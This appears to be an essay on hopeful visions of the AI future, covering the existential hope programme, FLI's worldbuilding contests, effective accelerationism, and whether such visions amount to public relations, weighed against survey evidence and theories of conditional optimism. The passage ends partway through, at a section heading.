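# Hopeful visions of the AI future: advocacy, public relations and accelerationist co-optation

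## Hopeful AI visions and accelerationism: who is involved

Hopeful visions of the AI future are essays, scenarios, short stories, podcasts and films that describe a desirable world with advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the people who make them say that news and films already show plenty of disasters, and that it is hard to steer towards a good future nobody has pictured. Since 2018, nonprofits have set up websites, courses and prize contests to produce such visions, and the heads of some AI companies have written their own.

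Hopeful visions of the AI future have drawn two complaints. One is that they advertise AI development, whatever their makers intend. The other concerns accelerationists, who want technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible with few restraints. Accelerationists describe similar futures, and critics suspect them of co-optation, or taking over another group's language, people or standing without granting what that group wants.

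Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost all of that work. Some researchers think superintelligence would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential.

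### Existential hope, from a definition to a programme

The phrase "existential hope" comes from philosophy. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defined it as the chance of an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves the future with much higher expected value than before. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. Their example is the origin of life, which may have greatly improved the planet's prospects.

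Under that definition, existential hope is a probability, the upside counterpart of existential risk. It is neither a mood nor specific to AI. Philosophers have kept the idea in this technical form. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the eucatastrophe as the "natural inverse" of an existential catastrophe.

The phrase reached a wider public through Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a research organisation that Christine Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded in 1986. In August 2018, Moore (2018) introduced readers to Duettmann's new website, ExistentialHope.com, which took its name from the 2015 report. The site had 24 pages of reading lists and suggestions for action, on subjects from life extension to moral philosophy. One page covered nuclear war, runaway AI and other threats, and listed many organisations working against them. Duettmann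 wanted to replace fatalism with an "intelligent optimism" that great futures are within reach "if we reach for them".

The site then fell quiet, and a member of the team that later redesigned it called it "long dormant" in *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good). Existential Hope is now a full programme of the Foresight Institute, directed by Beatrice Erkers, with a podcast, a newsletter with over 17,000 subscribers and seven fellows a year. Duettmann was the institute's chief executive until 2026 and now sits on its board, and Peterson is interim president.

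Foresight Institute's staff use "existential hope" more loosely than the philosophers do. Foresight's *What if the future could actually be good?* describes it as "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes. This makes it a belief rather than a chance, and so something an organisation can try to spread. The staff add that "Great outcomes aren't guaranteed" and depend on what people choose to do.

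The podcast's guests are varied, and include two who are not obvious choices for an advertising campaign. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist who works on keeping AI under human control, and Roman Yampolskiy argued in a June 2024 episode that people can control AI only by keeping it narrow.

### The other producers of hopeful visions

In January 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), better known for warnings, offered more than $100,000 in prizes for "worldbuilding", the creation of a coherent fictional world, as novelists and screenwriters do. Entrants had to describe a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looked bright. Each entry needed a timeline of events from 2022 onwards, two stories about a day in someone's life, a piece of art, video or music, and answers to questions such as how this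 world had avoided an AI arms race. According to FLI's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries took part.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained their reasons for the contest in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. They hoped to get people thinking more positively about the future, find ideas for policy work and meet collaborators from outside their usual network. They also wanted to "Update our messaging strategy". They wrote that vivid warnings can turn people against a technology altogether, and that communicators who want to avoid this need to present good outcomes alongside the bad ones. FLI therefore regarded the visions partly as a communications tool, although its message was mostly about danger.

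FLI followed its worldbuilding contest with other hopeful projects. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, announced the winners and a contest for television pilots set in a future that most people would want to live in. FLI backed the pilot contest with a Hollywood advisory group and the Writers Guild of America East. In 2023 it turned eight of the worldbuilding entries into a podcast series, *Imagine A World*. But in March 2023 it also published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In 2024 it ran *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest for creative work about the risks of superintelligence, with the same $20,000 top prize as the worldbuilding contest. Its summer 2026 newsletters have titles such as "Dangerously close".

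AI company leaders differ in that they sell the technology whose benefits they describe. Among them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are the best-known writers of such visions. They and their colleagues have also warned about AI. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis, recounts that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a May 2023 statement on the "risk of extinction from AI".

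XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions, has joined in with a contest for optimistic films. The nonprofit producers, at least, are a small circle of people who know one another, and XPRIZE already had links to the others. In April 2025 the Foresight Institute announced a free online course, made with FLI, on imagining good futures with AI. Its *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* lists Anousheh Ansari of XPRIZE and Anthony Aguirre of FLI among the guest lecturers. Peter Diamandis, who founded XPRIZE, has been on the Existential Hope podcast to talk about how Hollywood made AI a villain.

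### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared in May 2022, after FLI's contest closed for entries and before the winners were known. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. The name is a dig at effective altruism, and The New Atlantis counts that movement and the field of AI safety as e/acc's chief adversaries. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

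e/acc began as a joke, and its doctrine came a little later. In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which argues from thermodynamics that markets should develop new technology without control from above. The well-known investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, then added "e/acc" to their online profiles.

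The movement's most widely read text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October. In it, Andreessen declared "We believe in accelerationism" and listed "existential risk" among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology. Techno-optimism usually means the milder view that technology plays a key part in making good outcomes prevail over bad ones, which is compatible with wanting strict regulation. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm a16z, whose funds invest in technology companies, so he stands to gain from the growth he recommends. On 1 January 2026, the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation between the two founders that first aired in October 2023.

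The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", headed by Beff Jezos and bayeslord. The list also includes the physicist David Deutsch and the writer Kevin Kelly, who have both been guests on the Existential Hope podcast. This overlap is limited evidence of a connection, because people could be listed without their agreement. Adam Smith and John Galt, a character in a novel, are also on it. Still, the hopeful nonprofits and the accelerationists clearly draw on some of the same thinkers.

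### Three groups of critics

Critics who focus on AI's present harms think that talk of distant futures, good or bad, draws attention away from surveillance, biased systems and badly paid labour. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and one of these critics, called e/acc's founders "absolutely bonkers". A September 2023 column in The Irish Times made the objection in calmer terms, arguing that a technology billionaire's utopia may look different to a worker who has lost a job to AI, or to people whom a biased system treats unfairly.

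Critics who fear catastrophe often like the idea of a good future but distrust the way people imagine it. Several replied to FLI's launch post. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, so could not see how any story could be plausible under FLI's rules, which had AGI five years old and the great powers still in balance. A person partly responsible for the rules answered that they had deliberately kept the rest of the world familiar to vary one thing at a time.

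Another commenter had a deeper worry, that optimistic stories can change facts that nobody controls. If somebody had asked for such stories about COVID in January 2020, the commenter wrote, writers would have imagined a less infectious virus and better masks. A government that planned around those stories would have planned badly, because nobody could choose how infectious the virus was. The commenter's remedy, which is also a usable test for any hopeful vision, was to keep such facts realistic and have the good outcome come from the characters' actions, however difficult.

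The remaining critics reject forecasts of both paradise and apocalypse as hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and serve to attract money, attention or permission. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White argues that effective altruism and e/acc alike give only a "thin philosophical veneer" to the industry's old impulses. She is objecting to motives, so better AI would not answer her objection. Asparouhova, who is far friendlier to e/acc, takes a similar view of the warnings. She suggests in The New Atlantis that the technology industry may want regulation as a way to reassure itself of its importance during a slump. She offers this as a guess, without evidence about what any particular executive wanted.

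### How scholars sort the camps

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev divided the debate about AI risk into existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. They chose one manifesto-like text to represent each group and compared the groups' sociotechnical imaginaries, the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions support and people act out in public.

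They chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent existential risk. MIRI is a long-established organisation that warns of extinction from AI. They used Andreessen's manifesto to represent accelerationism, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with communities that technology has harmed, to represent critical scholarship. They applied discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text frames its subject, and asked of each text what future its writers want or fear, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much room is left for human choice.

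| Group | Future in the text | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk proponents | Human disempowerment or extinction, unless superintelligence is stopped or strictly controlled | Governments, through international coordination |
| Accelerationists | Ever-growing intelligence, energy and abundance, eventually among the stars | Entrepreneurs, in free markets |
| Critical AI scholars | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it | The communities themselves |

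Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' own remedy. But a forecast with an "unless" leaves the outcome to human choice, which is more or less the opposite of determinism. Their more useful point is that Andreessen's bright future also has a condition, freedom from regulation. If they are right, the presence of a condition is not enough to tell a careful optimist from an accelerationist, and one has to look at what the condition requires and of whom.

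Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed only one text per group, a small sample, and they call the result a snapshot. This limitation affects accelerationism most. Andreessen calls the union of technology and markets perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", whereas Jezos, in the *Notes*, counts himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move to non-biological forms. A study of the *Notes* instead of Andreessen's text would have described a rather different movement. Oldenburg and Papyshev also did not investigate how any of these ideas reach policymakers.

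Their scheme also has no row for the people who produce hopeful visions. FLI shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence but has paid people to imagine a happy 2045 with AGI in it. Foresight invites both guests who want AI kept narrow and guests whom Andreessen reveres. This in-between position opens the producers to suspicion, which comes down to three questions. Is producing hopeful visions a form of public relations for AI? Does it differ from boosterism, the message that technology will turn out well whatever anyone does to guide it? And do the funders shape the content of the visions?

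## The charge that hopeful visions are public relations

People who distrust hopeful talk about AI call it public relations, propaganda or hype, more or less interchangeably, while the people who produce it would call it advocacy. These are different activities, and someone can do one without doing the others.

| | Aim | Disclosure | Regard for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Support for a cause | Advocates say openly what they want | They pick favourable facts but believe what they say |
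| Public relations | A better reputation for a client, usually a company | The client may or may not be visible | Practitioners pick favourable facts and need not believe in the client |
| Propaganda | A belief or action in the audience, by whatever means work | Propagandists often hide the source or the purpose | They use truth and falsehood alike, as it suits them |
| Hype | Money, attention or permission | Promoters are usually loud and open | Their claims outrun the evidence, whether or not they believe them |

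An essay on the website of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) defines hype more broadly to include promotion, exaggeration, "collective frenzy" and strong emotion. Hype in that sense can come from a crowd as much as from a single speaker, and people can add to it in good faith.

Public relations, unlike the rest, has a client. It can also be entirely true, as when a press release describes a drug that works. So a critic who calls a hopeful vision public relations has to say whom it serves, but doesn't have to show that it is false. Identifying the client is easy when Sam Altman writes about the benefits of AI, and harder when a nonprofit pays strangers to write stories set in 2045.

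### The argument and its three versions

Salvaggio (2025), in *Future Fatigue*, comes close to the full charge when he calls hype "a tool for recruiting investors and limiting regulatory interference". Applied to hopeful visions and set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Hopeful visions credit AI with great future goods.
2. This makes people readier to fund AI development or to permit it.
3. AI companies and their investors gain from that readiness.
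4. So hopeful visions serve as public relations for AI, whatever their authors intend.

Premise 1 is true of most hopeful visions, although they often credit people as well as AI. For instance, entrants in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest had to explain how their world had avoided an AI arms race, which would depend partly on diplomacy.

Premise 3 is plausible, but it depends on what people become more willing to permit. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it added $50. Goodwill this sensitive to energy bills is of limited use to a company that needs planning permission.

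Critics also mean different things by the charge. Some mean that the makers of a vision set out to improve AI's reputation. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025), in *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, make a similar claim about technology hype in general, which they call "a deliberate project" that steers people's imaginations towards futures that often benefit elites. To prove such intent behind a particular vision, a critic needs evidence of it, such as a brief, an internal plan or an admission. The Future of Life Institute's wish to update its "messaging strategy" is evidence of that kind, but its message was mostly about danger. Dario Amodei's worry about sounding like propaganda shows that he saw the risk, but it is not an admission that he set out to improve AI's reputation.

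Other critics mean that AI companies or their investors pay for the visions and that the money shapes them. To support this charge, they need a record of payments and some sign that the content would otherwise have been different, since a donation alone may only show that the donor already liked the work. They could compare what the same people wrote before and after a grant, or compare funded visions with unfunded ones.

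The four steps above set out the effect version of the charge, in which the visions help AI companies by influencing an audience. This version can hold even if the authors are honest and their finances are clean. But it needs evidence that hopeful visions make people more willing to fund or permit AI, so it depends almost entirely on premise 2.

### Do hopeful visions make people readier to permit AI?

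Investors fund AI, and the public permits it through governments. Most of the evidence is about the public, and some of it favours the critics. In *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran three survey experiments using scenarios about generative AI. Participants accepted the technology more readily when they thought it useful and easy to use, and less readily when the scenario involved a risk, above all the loss of their own property. But people can accept a tool without wanting its makers to build a more powerful one, and finding a chatbot useful is very different from reading an essay about the end of disease.

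People who see AI as an opportunity do not necessarily want it unregulated. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that the belief that AI will make life easier was the strongest predictor of whether survey respondents saw it as an opportunity. Among those respondents, support for legal rules varied with their opinion of existing policy. These are correlations, so they cannot show what would happen if someone changed people's beliefs.

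In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, researchers gave about half of 993 parents information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools erode quantitative skills in the long run. Both groups initially thought that AI helps with such skills. The informed group came to believe, on average, that it harms them. Their demand for AI tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose.

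The result partly supports the critics, because it shows that information can change people's political views without changing what they buy. If good news has the opposite effect to bad news, a hopeful vision could weaken support for regulation without winning AI companies any customers. But this result came from bad news, so it does not establish that good news works that way.

A much larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), did include good news. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They assigned people to read five headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that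 differences in tone would not distort the comparison.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They found no consistent evidence that it does. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but people still worried more about immediate harms. In one of the three experiments, the existential headlines appeared to make immediate harms seem less significant, but this effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test on a larger sample.

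The group relevant to premise 2 is the one that read about benefits. In at least one of the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for a petition on responsible AI, support for AI governance policies and feelings towards AI, but they do not report in the main text of their article whether the benefit headlines affected any of these. The study therefore tests the distraction argument well but barely tests premise 2.

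The study's one relevant finding is that participants already thought AI was more likely to bring benefits than existential catastrophe. A writer who wants to convince such people that AI could do good is arguing for something they already believe.

A newer experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), leaves the same gap. Researchers asked people for their views before and after they read a packet about AI. Four of the packets differed in the technology they described and in whether the language made it sound human. A fifth, called "Doomsday", collected articles about severe, large-scale risks. No packet covered large-scale benefits. A proper test of premise 2 would give some people a hopeful vision and others a neutral text of the same length, then ask both groups about a specific policy, such as a licensing law or public money for computing.

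Public opinion has not moved as it would after a successful publicity campaign. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said it was developing too quickly. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives almost the same figure for February, with 63% answering "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly".

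Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, checked whether results like these come from the wording of the questions. He compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio was about two to one in 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Nonprofits and company leaders published many of their hopeful visions in the years between.

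The polls rule out a large success for the visions, but they cannot show that the visions had no effect. Few respondents can have read an entry in a worldbuilding contest, and opinion might have soured further without the essays of Altman and Amodei. The polls also give some support to a critic who favours the intent version, because an industry that most people distrust has more reason to want publicity.

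Premise 2 may also be weaker than it looks, because the polls suggest that people can believe in AI's benefits, and even enjoy some of them, while wanting it to slow down. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is one example. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) records deep scepticism even though chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024 and roughly one adult in four now uses one every day. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* likewise found that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more of them were using AI products. A short story seems unlikely to turn people into supporters of faster development if daily chatbot use does not.

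The closest evidence about the effect on investors concerns warnings rather than hopeful visions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered the claim that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew to nearly eight times its 2022 level, reaching $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the talk had caused the rise. They thought the simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had attracted the money and the faster development that followed had caused the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that answer, but the reasoning is sound and applies equally to hopeful visions. A product that impressed people could have led both to essays about wonderful futures and to investment in AI companies.

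### From a benefit to a function

Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, it does not follow that hopeful visions serve as public relations, because people can benefit from something that does not exist to serve them. A campaign for cycle lanes benefits bicycle manufacturers. Nobody would call the campaigners publicists for the bicycle industry for that reason alone, though people might if the manufacturers had paid for the campaign's leaflets or were handing them out in their shops.

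Public relations is the function of a hopeful vision only if the benefit to AI companies helps explain why the vision exists or why so many people have come across it. Otherwise, the benefit is a side effect. Similarly, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the thumping noise is a side effect.

Payment by the companies would supply that explanation, so the effect version is much stronger when a critic can add the money version to it. Selection would also supply it. If company leaders and friendly journalists repeat the rosiest visions and ignore the ones that demand strict regulation, the visions the public sees will serve the companies, even if no author meant them to. A critic could test for selection by comparing the visions people write with the ones that get passed around. Without payment or selection, premises 1 to 3 establish only that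 hopeful visions happen to benefit AI companies.

### Is doom public relations as well?

Many critics make the same charge against predictions of catastrophe, which they treat as another form of hype. The linguist Emily Bender is among the best known of these critics. *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) reviews *The AI Doc: How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which premiered at the Sundance film festival in January 2026. In the film, Daniel Roher, one of its two directors, is expecting his first child and worried about AI. He interviews people who fear it and becomes convinced that misery or extinction lies ahead. His wife asks him to find some hope, so he interviews enthusiasts. After a third round of conversations about how to steer between the extremes, he decides that the heads of the AI companies hold all the power and interviews them.

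Muldowney and Bender say the film spreads "hype of the doomer-booster variety". They object that Roher checked nothing and let extravagant claims go unchallenged, including one that AI can find the patterns of the entire universe. In their view, the pessimists and the optimists believe in the same imaginary technology, which will supposedly arrive once companies have enough computing power and data. They also cite a Variety report that the publicity teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed.

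Bender was interviewed for this film and also for *Ghost in the Machine*, the rival documentary that the review praises, so she is not a disinterested reviewer. The publicists' approval is still evidence, because their job is to know what helps their employers. But it only shows what they expected, and the review contains no evidence about what audiences concluded.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for part of this problem. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* explains it as criticism that feeds on hype and inflates it. A critic who warns that a product will control everyone's mind, for example, has accepted the manufacturer's account of how well it works. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes criti-hype more narrowly as a kind of "techno doomerism", but Vinsel has also applied the term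 to academic work on surveillance by technology companies.

The essay in UMBAU, a journal of the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, treats the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause in advanced AI training as public relations. On this view, the institute was promoting AI when it warned about nonhuman minds. Its critics think it was also doing so when it paid for stories about a happy 2045.

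Several critics have tried to explain how warnings about AI could help the companies that build it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that when these companies talk about catastrophe, they cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point out that the risk of extinction costs a company nothing in the near term, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that institutes with corporate leanings help the industry spread speculation when they study AI's hazards.

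If hopeful and frightening forecasts are both public relations, the charge cannot be specific to hope. The critics would mostly accept this. They object to the assumption, common to both kinds of forecast, that immensely powerful AI is on its way. Loi and colleagues say that once people take this for granted, they stop asking what kinds of AI they want and ask only how to prepare for the kind they are going to get. Forecasts of paradise and of extinction can both have that effect, and critics who write about warehouse surveillance or biased software can fairly say that their own accounts do not.

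That answer is consistent, but it requires Premise 2 to be true of fear as well as hope, and among ordinary people the evidence suggests otherwise. Bad news about AI made parents more supportive of restrictions, and scenarios involving risk made participants in Ma and colleagues' study less willing to accept the technology. Frightening people therefore looks like a poor way to win the public's permission. So the charge can apply specifically to hope after all, at least where public opinion is concerned, because the effect it depends on is plausible for hopeful visions and unlikely for warnings.

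The critics have a stronger case when they look beyond public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the simple idea that talk of doom distracts individuals, but adds that the result leaves open how such talk affects funding, institutional agendas and the attention of regulators. O'Sullivan's case rests on effects like these, but one of his examples counts against it. He complains that the American executive order of October 2023 on AI aimed its strictest duties at the largest models, whose developers had to share technical information with the government and show that they met safety limits. The order may have neglected other problems, but it did not give those companies the light regulation that he thinks the warnings are meant to secure.

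It is also unclear whether the forecasts are inflated. When the essay in UMBAU appeared, many people shared its view that ChatGPT was a technically sophisticated chatbot with no idea what it was doing. AI systems have become far more capable since then, and calling the next generation "imaginary" is riskier than it was in 2023. This weakens the accusation of hype, which depends on claims going beyond the evidence, but not the accusation of public relations, since a company can advertise with true claims.

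Some critics of AI are dissatisfied with the word "hype". *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* calls accusations of hype "dangerously inadequate", because correcting false claims often has little to do with the most pressing problems. Vinsel later gave similar advice in a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises. He scolds researchers for studying whatever technology is fashionable instead of the things that hurt people now.

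### The advocates' answer

Advocates of hopeful visions reply that a public without a positive goal cannot judge what it is offered. A town council with a plan for its high street can tell a developer which proposals fit, while a council without one can only accept or reject whatever the developer brings. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritize protecting US workers and keeping AI under human control. Those priorities set conditions for AI companies but do not amount to a positive goal.

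Some critics agree with part of the advocates' case. Salvaggio argues that utopian and dystopian hype both respond to "the only vision of a future anybody is offering at all", which is more or less the advocates' own complaint. He distinguishes hope from hype by the role of politics. Hype, in his account, is the promise that AI will do the work of institutions, experts and coalitions, so that nobody has to compromise. Hope is the belief that people can still steer a flawed democracy, and he sees a place in it for AI that predicts wildfires or makes better use of renewable energy. A hopeful vision would meet his standard if voters and legislators did much of the work, but not if a superintelligence solved everything for them.

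However, people may need less of a vision than the advocates suppose. *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports on eight discussion groups in Australia whose participants were polled during the discussions. By the end, both enthusiasts and sceptics had tended to move towards "somewhat support". The most common view was that AI could do a lot of good under certain conditions, and one participant wanted to know what it would be used for and whether patients' information would be safe. These people were able to judge what was on offer with a specific use of AI to discuss and some time to think.

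The advocates' answer also depends on how much a vision leaves open. Entrants in the Future of Life Institute's contest had to assume that AGI would be built, the assumption Loi and colleagues object to. This ruled out visions of a happy 2045 in which people had decided not to build AGI, which might have appealed to many of the Americans who think AI is moving too fast.

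## Conditional and unconditional optimism

People who produce hopeful visions of the AI future can deny being boosters by arguing that they never promised anything. They say the future could be wonderful if people do certain things, and that a booster leaves out the condition. This defence is fair when they specify what those things are, but they often don't. The distinction between conditional and unconditional optimism is older than the current argument about AI, and the best-known version comes from an economist discussing the price of natural resources.

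### Presents and treehouses

In the summer of 2016, the economist Paul Romer discussed a paper by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff at an academic meeting. They had found that people now extract hundreds of times more resources each year than they did two centuries ago, yet prices show no long-run tendency to rise. Someone asked how to reconcile this good news with the danger of climate change. Romer answered in *Conditional Optimism* by comparing two children. One is waiting for presents, and Romer calls this complacent optimism. The other wants to build a treehouse and thinks it could turn out really well with some wood, some nails and a few friends to help. Romer calls this conditional optimism.

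This view rests on Romer's own theory of growth, in which technological progress comes from things people do. Progress looks free because its benefits have been so large and the cost of producing them so small, but it still takes work, and people can put their effort into the wrong things. For example, fossil fuel is too cheap because the market imposes no charge for emitting greenhouse gases, so an inventor who finds a cheaper way to extract it makes matters worse.

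Romer proposed a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and that governments commit to raising steadily. He wanted people to avoid paying it. Inventors would anticipate the increases and find ways to give people what they want without the emissions, until the rate was so high that nobody paid it or cared. If governments do this, he wrote, the world can end extreme poverty, raise living standards and start to reduce the harm it does to nature.

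Romer applied the same idea to jobs in an interview with Brancaccio and Mehta (2018), *Why Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer sees the economy*. A century ago, people feared that machines would destroy their livelihoods, and it would have been complacent to tell them that everything would work out. Americans responded with a campaign to give everyone a high school education, which prepared them for the new kinds of work. The twentieth century went well, in Romer's view, "because we did things to make sure it turned out fine". This is a useful reply to the argument that AI will be fine because earlier technologies were. If people worked to make those technologies turn out well, their record is little evidence of what happens without such effort.

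Romer also believed that conditional optimism is better than pessimism at getting people to act, because pessimism leads to denial, apathy and recrimination. His only evidence was the example of the Club of Rome, whose warnings in the 1970s that fossil fuels would run out he considered mistaken and counterproductive. In the experiment with 993 parents, bad news about AI made them more willing to support collective restrictions, which is evidence against his view. His distinction between conditional and unconditional optimism doesn't depend on this claim about motivation.

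### Optimism about what?

The economics blogger Noah Smith made a similar distinction in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published in October 2023 within a week of Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto. He separated "positive" techno-optimism, the belief that plenty of useful technology is left to discover, from "normative" techno-optimism, the belief that new technology will make the world better. Smith, for example, expected huge advances in autonomous drones but thought armies would be the main users. He then divided each kind of optimism into passive and active forms, which he also called unconditional and conditional.

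| | Technology will keep advancing | Technology will improve human life |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (unconditional) | Whatever people do | Whatever people do |
| Active (conditional) | Only if people take the right actions | Only if people take the right actions |

A person can hold different views in the two columns. For example, they might think AI will advance whatever governments do but will benefit people only under good policies.

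Smith puts himself mostly in the bottom row. He thinks societies spend too little on research because most of the benefit of an invention goes to people who did not pay for it, and he worries that political division in the United States will make this worse. He also points out that it took many years of labour, safety and environmental law to make factories tolerable and cars safe. Although he endorsed Andreessen's manifesto, he thinks innovation needs government, bureaucracy and even monopolies, which Andreessen lists as enemies.

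Dave Karpf, a critic of the manifesto, replied that Smith's active optimism was "little more than a framing exercise". Karpf is not a techno-optimist, but he agreed with both statements in Smith's bottom row and showed that a pessimist could make the same points in a crankier voice. He argued that a Luddite also thinks technology will improve the world only if policies and the balance of power change. Karpf cared about whether people were willing to work on those policies, whatever their mood.

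Karpf's second objection is a stronger challenge to the distinction. Like Oldenburg and Papyshev, he noticed that Andreessen's bright future has a condition. On his reading, regulators, journalists and sustainability advocates all have to stay out of the way. Karpf therefore called this optimism a political project and saw nothing passive in it. In a passage on markets in the manifesto, which a16z published, Andreessen compares restraint to a boot on people's throats and suggests that incomes rise each time someone lifts it a little further. So Andreessen also belongs in the bottom row of the table, next to people who want more regulation.

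### Danaher's modest defence

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher sets out what an optimist about technology has to believe. He defines optimism as the stance that good prevails over bad, now or in the future, so a small improvement in a terrible world would not count. Techno-optimists add that technology plays a key role in this. They differ on how far good prevails, how certain this is and how much technology contributes.

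In the strongest version of techno-optimism, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is necessary and sufficient for it. In the moderate version, good will probably prevail by a moderate margin, and technology plays an important part. In the weakest version, good might prevail by a narrow margin, and technology is important but not decisive.

Danaher says that a person defending any of these forms of techno-optimism needs four premises. They must state the present or future facts, say which values they are using to judge them, show that good prevails over bad by those values, and show that technology plays a key part in making it so. Critics can attack all four. Some reject the values, for instance by denying that more wealth and choice make a better life. Others say that growth will exhaust the planet's resources, or that people soon get used to any improvement and want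 more. Danaher thinks techno-optimists have reasonable replies, such as that longer lives and fewer deadly illnesses remain good even after people get used to them.

Danaher accepts more of two other criticisms. One is that technology alone is not enough, since people can use it for good or ill. The nuclear bomb, for example, gave few people hope. He agrees, and says that societies also need institutions for generating ideas, selecting the good ones and turning them into things. Markets select ideas that make money and democracies select ideas that are popular, but neither selects specifically for ideas that make good prevail. Any plausible techno-optimism therefore depends on the right institutions as well as the right technology.

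The other is that nobody can predict technology far enough ahead to be confident about it. Danaher considers this criticism unanswerable in a sense, though it counts equally against confident pessimism. He concludes that strong techno-optimism is indefensible and offers a modest version made up of four claims:

- It is rational to believe that technology could play a key role in making good prevail.
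- Whether it does depends in part on what people do together.
- Believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to act, and so makes success more likely.
- People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

The third claim is the weakest. Danaher supports it with research in which people with positive beliefs about their own health or romantic relationships tended to do better. But those people had much control over their own habits. Someone who is confident that humanity will manage AI well may equally decide to leave it to others. Danaher partly allows for this by warning against the belief that everything will be fine and one can sit back, and by saying that optimism has to come with action.

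### Hope without good odds

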